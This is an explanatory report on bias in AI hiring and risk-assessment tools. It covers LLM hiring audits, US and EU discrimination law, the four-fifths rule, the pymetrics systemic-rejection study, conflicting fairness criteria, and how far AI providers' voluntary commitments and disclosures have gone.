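Other hiring audits have found preferences for men or women, and for white or Black applicants. Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn whole documents into lists of numbers, to find the résumés most similar to a job description. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models whether to call an applicant. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate what salary an applicant would earn.

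| Audit | Signs of identity | Task | Result for gender | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Names | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Men favoured in 51.9% of tests, women in 11.1% | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% |
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 on | Names | Answer yes or no for one applicant | Women ahead by up to 5.8 points, or no clear gap | Black names ahead by up to 3.0 points, or no clear gap |
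| Rozado | Names and a stated trait | Choose one of two people | Women chosen 56.4% of the time | Almost no difference |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and gendered descriptions | Estimate a salary | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Less consistent between models |

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of models. An embedding model only measures similarity and doesn't generate answers about whom to hire, so training in how to answer such questions is unlikely to affect the result. Wilson and Caliskan's percentages count the tests in which one group came out ahead, not how far ahead it was. To mirror the US population, they also chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as their names for Black men, so part of the preference could be for familiar names.

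A model's age seems to matter too. Gao and colleagues' audit included three OpenAI models from different years. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the audit, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white applicants from pre-training text, that post-training then overcorrected it, and that later methods came closer to neutral.

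The evidence for that history comes largely from one old model. The history is also hard to reconcile with Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment, where the pre-trained models already slightly favoured Black candidates. But those models were given a stated race instead of a name, and nobody has published the pre-trained version of GPT-3.5-turbo for comparison.

Having to choose between two people can make a tiny preference visible. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs and swapped the male and female names between them. Rozado found that the models chose women more often, but when they rated each CV on its own, women averaged 8.65 out of 10 and men 8.61. Few employers would notice a difference of 0.04, but a candidate who always scored 0.04 higher would win every forced choice.

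A stated trait tends to have a stronger effect than a name alone. When Rozado removed the gender field in his 2026 experiment but kept the names, the share of women chosen fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. The small difference between ethnic groups disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as gender, since the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the answers would cancel this effect.

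The question can also change the result. When Rozado asked whom to lay off, evict or blame, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, so they did not select women more often regardless of the consequences. The salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' audit favoured men even though the work history, education and skills were identical. One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and employers have tended to pay men more. A hiring question may instead prompt the model to follow a norm of fairness.

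Part of that salary gap came from the wording of the résumés, which described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When the male and female versions of 300 résumés used identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

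The wording of a job advert can matter even when the résumé stays the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small open models rated women as less suitable when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". But the job titles changed along with the wording, from posts such as regional director to patient care coordinator, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the words. The Register (2025) describes a study in which six mid-sized open models, given 332,044 real Indian job adverts, tended to favour men over equally qualified women, so making a model choose between two candidates does not always favour women.

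An employer therefore learns little from an audit that used a different model or task. Most hiring audits also give men and women the same qualifications, so they do not test for the kind of bias Guilbeault found. A model could favour women in such a test and still harm them if it also wrote their résumés and gave them less experience than men.

### What outsiders can trace to the data

How far outsiders can trace a bias depends on what the provider publishes. With a closed model such as GPT-5, they can compare answers but not training stages. If the provider releases the model both before and after post-training, as Meta and Alibaba have done, outsiders can see which stage changed its behaviour but not which examples were responsible. To link a bias to particular text, they also need the training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications,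 reports that major developers keep their data sources secret for commercial reasons.

Even a complete set of training data would not by itself reveal the source of a bias, because training leaves no record of which example changed which of the model's internal numbers. Researchers can count how often a group appears in the data, as Wang, Shen and Thaler did, but to show that those examples caused a bias, they would normally have to change the examples and retrain the model.

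Training on text from older models also makes the two stages harder to separate. If a post-trained chatbot wrote some of that text, the next model could learn its biases during pre-training. A small advantage for women in a pre-trained model might come from human writing or from an earlier chatbot. Rozado adds that a finished product may contain hidden instructions from its developer, which can change its answers without further training.

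Nobody outside OpenAI can tell why the preference for white names in GPT-3.5-turbo was absent from the company's later models. OpenAI may have changed the web text, the human raters, the examples they rated or something else. It controls the models and the data, so it could investigate by changing one of these at a time and retraining.

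## When a skewed output counts as discrimination

In tests by Wang, Shen and Thaler, post-trained language models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Anyone who can run the models can measure this unequal output, but the measurement doesn't settle the moral question of whether the output is unfair or the legal question of whether an employer who relied on it would break the law.

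A model that screens patients for breast cancer will flag far more women than men. This is unequal but not unfair, because far more women have the disease. A hiring model that marked people down for their taste in music would be unfair, but discrimination law does not protect musical taste as it does sex, ethnicity, religion and disability.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. But the Act never defines such a risk, as Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook for Europe's public equality bodies. The definitions of unlawful discrimination come from older laws, which legislators wrote with human decisions in mind.

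### Treatment, impact and justification

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. European law calls it direct discrimination. When its records included sex, the hiring model in the worked example did this by scoring women lower than equally qualified men. American claimants usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when a model learned the difference in scoring and nobody chose it.

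Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Claimants do not have to show intent. When the employer deleted the sex column, the model relied on membership of a women's football team instead, and the employer interviewed all the men but only half the women. Mittelstadt expects indirect discrimination to be far more common than direct discrimination in AI systems.

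A large gap can still be lawful if the employer can justify it. Suppose a warehouse asks applicants to lift 25 kilograms, and 90% of men but 45% of women succeed. Under the US Civil Rights Act, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because staff lift such loads every day. Even then, as HR-Guide's *EEO* explains, a claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative, such as a cheap hoist, that would have met its legitimate needs without the same impact. European law similarly requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

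The football team has no bearing on the job, so the employer could not justify using it. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device, including an AI system, raises the same legal question of whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

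Disparate treatment is much harder to excuse. Both legal systems allow only narrow exceptions, such as casting a woman in a female role. An employer that tries to remove a disparate impact by setting a lower pass mark for women may therefore commit disparate treatment against men.

### The four-fifths test

As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially different selection rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the hiring example, the managers hired 30% of women and 60% of men, so the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) was 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8.

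The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and the employer tosses a coin to decide whether to hire each one. The impact ratio for one sex or the other will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time, even though everyone had the same chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written soon after the agencies introduced the rule, showed that it can produce large errors, both missing real differences and raising false alarms.

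A significance test addresses this by asking how easily chance could have produced the gap. A common version calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups really had the same chance of selection, z would be beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

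| Applicants in each group | Selected from each group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 60 and 30 | 0.50 | 4.26 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 and 2,250 | 0.90 | 5.01 |

A ratio of 0.5 could easily be due to chance when each group has 10 applicants, but with 5,000 in each group, even a ratio of 0.9 is almost certainly not due to chance. The last row passes the four-fifths test, but the regulations allow agencies to act on smaller gaps that are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

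Failing the test does not prove that an employer discriminated. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) contrasts courts, which use such tests after the event to decide whether a practice needs closer scrutiny, with developers, who use them in advance as a training target. A model that barely reaches 0.8 on a developer's test sample could easily fall short with a different set of applicants. It could also reach the target without measuring anything relevant to the job.

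Passing the test does not rule out discrimination either. If a language model chooses women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, the men's impact ratio is about 0.88, which is above the threshold. But the model's choices depended on the applicants' stated sex, so a rejected man might have a claim of disparate treatment.

The Justice Department declared the guidelines behind the test unconstitutional in June 2026, but its opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

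### How pooling hides a disparity

The test's result also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, and the same vendor's software screens them all.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
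| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The software fails the test badly for each job, but the pooled figures are perfectly equal. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the software's preference for Black applicants for the warehouse job.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the software selects 60% of applicants from every group for one job and 20% for another. If 80 white applicants apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while 20 Black applicants apply for the first and 80 for the second, the software selects 52 white applicants and 28 Black ones. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the selection rates within each job were equal. An auditor therefore needs the figures for each job to interpret a pooled result.

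### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real decisions, using records from the hiring-test company pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely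 to look at those who weren't recommended.

The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own analysis had found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, but that analysis pooled all positions and employers.

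Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. They then applied both the four-fifths test and the significance test to each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

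Some of those 136 could be flukes, because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by chance. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
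|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The affected positions were only one in ten, but they received a quarter of Black people's applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320. Gaps between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact against women at 1.75% of positions and against men at 0.1%.

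These figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race. The researchers expect the true number of affected applications to be higher, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few people stated their race. The US test is only a benchmark for much of the data, because the applicants came from many countries and London was the most common city.

It is unclear why the debiasing failed for so many positions, because the researchers could not see how pymetrics developed each model. The applicants may have differed from the people pymetrics tested the models on. Similarly, Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model became skewed in a new direction when the city used it on new applications.

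The study is strong evidence of adverse impact, but it does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs or how well the models predicted it, so they could not judge whether an employer could justify the gaps. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes further and states that such tools "increase racial bias". Establishing that would require knowing whom the same employers would have chosen without the software, which the data do not show.

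In the nearest comparison, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. This is lower than 10.6%, but the two studies measured different things, so the figures do not show whether the games were fairer than human recruiters.

The data are also several years old, and a model that scores games may behave differently from a language model that reads résumés. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over another company's hiring software, concerns whether a vendor is itself liable for such gaps.

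### Rejected everywhere

When one vendor screens for many employers, the same people may also fail repeatedly, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who applied to four positions in a year did not get four fresh assessments. In 42 cases, employers shared a model, although few people applied to two employers that did.

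Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic rejection exceeded this baseline for every number of applications examined. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, roughly 20 people, were rejected from all ten.

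The researchers repeated the calculation for the experiment with fictitious applications, where employers used a variety of screening methods, and found that rejections matched the baseline. They conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

A weakness of that comparison is that real applicants vary in quality, whereas the experimenters designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Four recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the same unqualified person, so some of the excess could be due to the applicants rather than the vendor. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure applicant quality.

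They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people tend to apply for similar jobs, so the researchers also simulated people applying only to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them. In that simulation, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

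Systemic rejection is not necessarily discrimination in the legal sense. Someone whose style of play the models score poorly may be rejected by every employer without belonging to any protected group, and discrimination law then offers no remedy. Each employer could also pass the four-fifths test, because the harm shows up only when one person's results are compared across employers.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

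Even an auditor with complete records has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed hundreds of measures of fairness, and some of the most popular cannot all be satisfied at once.

Suppose a court uses a tool to predict which defendants will reoffend if released. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants would reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In both groups, the tool rates 80% of those who would reoffend as high risk (true positives), along with 20% of those who would not (false positives).

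In group A, the tool correctly flags 40 of the 50 people who would reoffend and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50. In group B, it correctly flags 16 of the 20 who would reoffend and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the group flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% |
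| False positive balance | Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of all predictions that are right | 80% | 80% |

The tool meets three of the criteria and fails the other two. A high-risk rating is right four times out of five in group A but only half the time in group B, because group B has fewer reoffenders and more people the tool can wrongly flag.

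A better programmer could not fix this by adjusting the tool. If *t* is the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the share of the group who would reoffend, the share of flags that are right is

*tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the result still depends on *b*, so the flags are equally reliable for both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

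Meeting one of the failed criteria would mean breaking another criterion. To make 80% of flags right in group B while still catching 16 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only 4 of the other 80 people, or 5%. People who would not reoffend would then be four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. To flag 50% of both groups, the tool would have to flag 50 people in group B, where only 20 would reoffend, so at least 30 of those flags would be wrong.

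### Who defends which criterion

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. ProPublica was defending equal false positive rates, whereas Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, defended predictive parity and replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right about the numbers because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

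Each criterion addresses a different person's concern. A judge who reads a rating wants to know how often such ratings are right, and would be misled if the answer depended on race. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the risk of a false alarm, and Amsterdam chose a criterion similar to the defendant's for its welfare model. Obermeyer and colleagues were closer to the judge's position when they objected that hospital software gave the same score to Black patients who were sicker than white patients.

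Demographic parity has its strongest support in hiring, lending and education. The four-fifths test is a loose version of it, though employers may justify a gap. Mittelstadt considers demographic parity appropriate where past data probably reflect prejudice and nobody agrees on what the right decisions would have been. He recommends equal opportunity for cancer screening, where doctors can establish who was ill and a missed case does the most harm. For police searches, where the main harm is wrongly identifying someone, he recommends predictive parity or equal false positive rates. This narrows the choice but does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over those two criteria.

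Opponents of demographic parity object that it can require an employer or a court to ignore real differences between people. Its defenders can answer that part of the gap between groups A and B may come from inaccurate labels, such as uneven arrest records, rather than real differences. Every other criterion in the table relies on those labels. Demographic parity does not use them, so it avoids their errors but cannot show whether the tool flagged the right people.

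The AI Act leaves much of this choice to providers. They must explain why their performance measures are appropriate, but Mittelstadt expects the technical standards under the Act to cover how to measure gaps in performance, not which gaps are unlawful. Providers also declare what level of accuracy to expect for particular groups. A provider of skin cancer software could declare high accuracy for patients with lighter skin and low accuracy for patients with darker skin. The software would then be working as intended when it missed tumours in patients with darker skin.

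## What AI providers' voluntary commitments have delivered

Defenders of self-regulation would leave even more to providers than the EU AI Act does, and let them write the standards too.

### The case for self-regulation

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they can take effect sooner than binding rules. In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments to the White House and promised to act on them immediately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives August 2025 as the start date for the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models, and August 2026 for the penalties for breaking them.

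Providers also know more about their models than officials do, and they can retrain a model to find the source of a bias. A detailed rule may be out of date by the time it applies. If lawmakers in 2023 had ordered providers to correct the preference for white names that GPT-3.5-turbo showed in a hiring audit, they would have targeted a bias that the newer OpenAI models in the same audit did not have.

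*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. They also let a company follow the same practices in countries with different laws.

Trust has commercial value too. A bank that buys a biased lending model risks being sued, so a provider that can show its model is fair has a selling point. Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox (2000) explain that defenders of self-regulation expect companies to embarrass laggards, come to share new norms and teach one another what works, even if nobody can punish a company for breaking the rules.

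Some providers have corrected bias voluntarily. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women after the *Gender Shades* audit, and the maker of the hospital software worked with researchers to replace its cost label. Outsiders had found both of those problems, but Amazon discovered the bias in its recruiting tool itself and eventually abandoned the project. These cases can't show how often providers act voluntarily, because a company that finds a bias and does nothing has no reason to announce it.

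### What companies promised the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, on subjects ranging from security to watermarks for AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than those already released or, in the September version, more powerful than the company's own best model. They did not cover software that scores welfare claims or job applicants' game results.

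Wang, Huang and their co-authors turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored each company on each indicator. The two agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking only because they made no image or audio generators. Without those 32 points, the companies earned 224 of the remaining 448, or 50%.

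A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

Three of the commitments mention bias, but the scores reveal little about it.

| Commitment | What the text promises on bias | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Significant attention to five kinds of risk, one of which is societal risks such as bias | 2 of 16 |
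| Public reporting | Discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias | 7 of 16 |
| Research on societal risks | Bias and discrimination appear in the heading, with no specific action | No indicator on bias |

The commitment in the last row refers to bias most prominently. In its heading, the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". But in the text underneath, they promise only to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage risks in general. The researchers drew four indicators from that text, none of them about bias. Adobe had published research on fairness, but it earned no credit here because the researchers did not count fairness research as safety research.

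The other two rows are also hard to interpret. Amazon described adversarial tests for fairness but did not receive the point for testing, because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested two of the other risks. It received the point for reporting because it described tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, but a model could pass these tests and still rank women's résumés below men's.

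An average of 53% is therefore weak evidence about bias in either direction. The wording is a more serious problem than the score, because nobody can say what would have counted as breaking the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report publicly on what they did. Without such a standard, companies judge themselves generously. Meta, for example, claimed that publishing publicly available material met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies.

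### What providers disclose about training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they reveal about their main model. Its latest edition, from December 2025, rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. The 2025 test was harder, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. It also covered four companies for the first time, all of which scored badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

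Still, some of the decline in transparency is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

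Training data was among the weakest areas. Five indicators covered the data's size, its language mix, its subject mix, whether an outside party could examine it, and whether the description was detailed enough for someone to recreate it. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data.

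IBM earned all five points and scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing, since the most secretive developers tend to be those thought to use the most computing power. But even a perfect score would reveal little about bias, because no indicator covers how the data represent different groups of people.

The results give some support to the argument about commercial trust. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks. But the first group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The pressure also comes from buyers, such as employers, not from the applicants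 the model rejects.

### What providers publish about fairness

When providers release a language model, they usually publish a model card or system card, which describes the model's tests and limitations. Some cards include tests for bias. Anthropic's 2024 addendum on Claude 3.5, for example, covers discrimination and stereotypes, according to Wang, Huang and their co-authors.

AI companies publish more detail on what their models can do than on the harm they might cause. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

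Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, compares which standard tests providers reported for seven leading models. Providers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of capability, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They reported five results on nine tests of safety and responsibility. One of these nine is the bias test BBQ, for which at most two of the seven models had a published result.

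Stanford HAI notes that the companies with empty entries do test internally but rarely publish results from tests that allow models to be compared. A standard test is also harder to design for fairness than for mathematics, because a measure that suits hiring may not suit medical diagnosis.

Publishing more BBQ scores would help only a little, since models with good scores still formed stereotypes in the hiring game. An employer needs results for its intended task, broken down by group and detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. The method matters as much as the decision to publish, as the pooled analysis by pymetrics showed.

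Written responsible-AI policies have become more common among companies that use AI. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of businesses without one fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. But a policy doesn't guarantee results, and only 12% of the organisations reported that no regulation had influenced their practices, so the survey can't show what companies would have done without regulation.

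### The chemical industry's longer record

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, but economists have studied self-regulation in the chemical industry over two decades. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

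The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

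King and Lenox used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

Weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, but this does not show that Responsible Care worked, because members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis members improved more slowly, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for lasting differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members.

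Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces such problems to the fact that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company that does nothing can benefit from the better reputation that others have built.

Later research found both a worse result and a better one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used predictors of membership, such as whether a company belonged to the trade association before the programme began.

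The same economists found that the programme prevented accidents, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

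One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while extra emissions mostly harm other people and are easy to miss. If so, biased hiring software is more like pollution, because the harm falls on rejected applicants, who rarely learn how the software treated anyone else.

The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Checking whether a company follows a management code may not reduce its pollution, particularly if the code sets no limit on pollution.

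### When self-regulation has worked

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

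From this comparison, King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and can find out what each company is doing. This is an untested hypothesis based on two industries. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, assess compliance impartially, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

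The White House commitments had few of these features. They included no penalties and no arrangement for monitoring whether companies kept them. Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, but they compete much harder. They do have the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members scored highest on the commitments. Membership may have helped, or the largest companies may have had more staff to write the documents that earn points.

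King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law already required plants inside and outside the programme to report their toxic emissions. NIST's published tests provide a similar public record for face recognition, though it is unclear how much they helped to narrow the gaps between groups. Hiring software has no comparable public record, and the study of four million applications depended on records from pymetrics itself.

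## Whether existing discrimination law reaches AI providers

Someone can accept that voluntary commitments have achieved little and still oppose new rules for AI, because discrimination is already illegal. On this view, an employer who buys biased software is legally responsible for the results, like any other employer, and courts can make companies hand over records they would never publish.

### Whom the law binds and what a claimant must show

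US discrimination laws mostly bind whoever makes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other traits, applies to employers and employment agencies, as do the federal laws on age and disability. Other statutes bind lenders and landlords. Buying the software from someone else does not excuse them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the EEOC has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes.

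A claimant who alleges disparate impact must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the specific practice at issue and show that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The employer has to justify the practice only after the claimant has done all three.

To prove discrimination by the hiring model that marked down members of a women's football team, a rejected player would have to show that the employer selected women at a much lower rate than men, and that the model was responsible rather than, for example, recruiters who ignored its scores. She starts with her own CV and a rejection email. The employer knows whom it interviewed, and perhaps only the vendor knows how the model produced its scores.

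### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. He alleges that its tools learned from biased data and discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only supplies software. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because he had not shown that the law covered Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting his second complaint.

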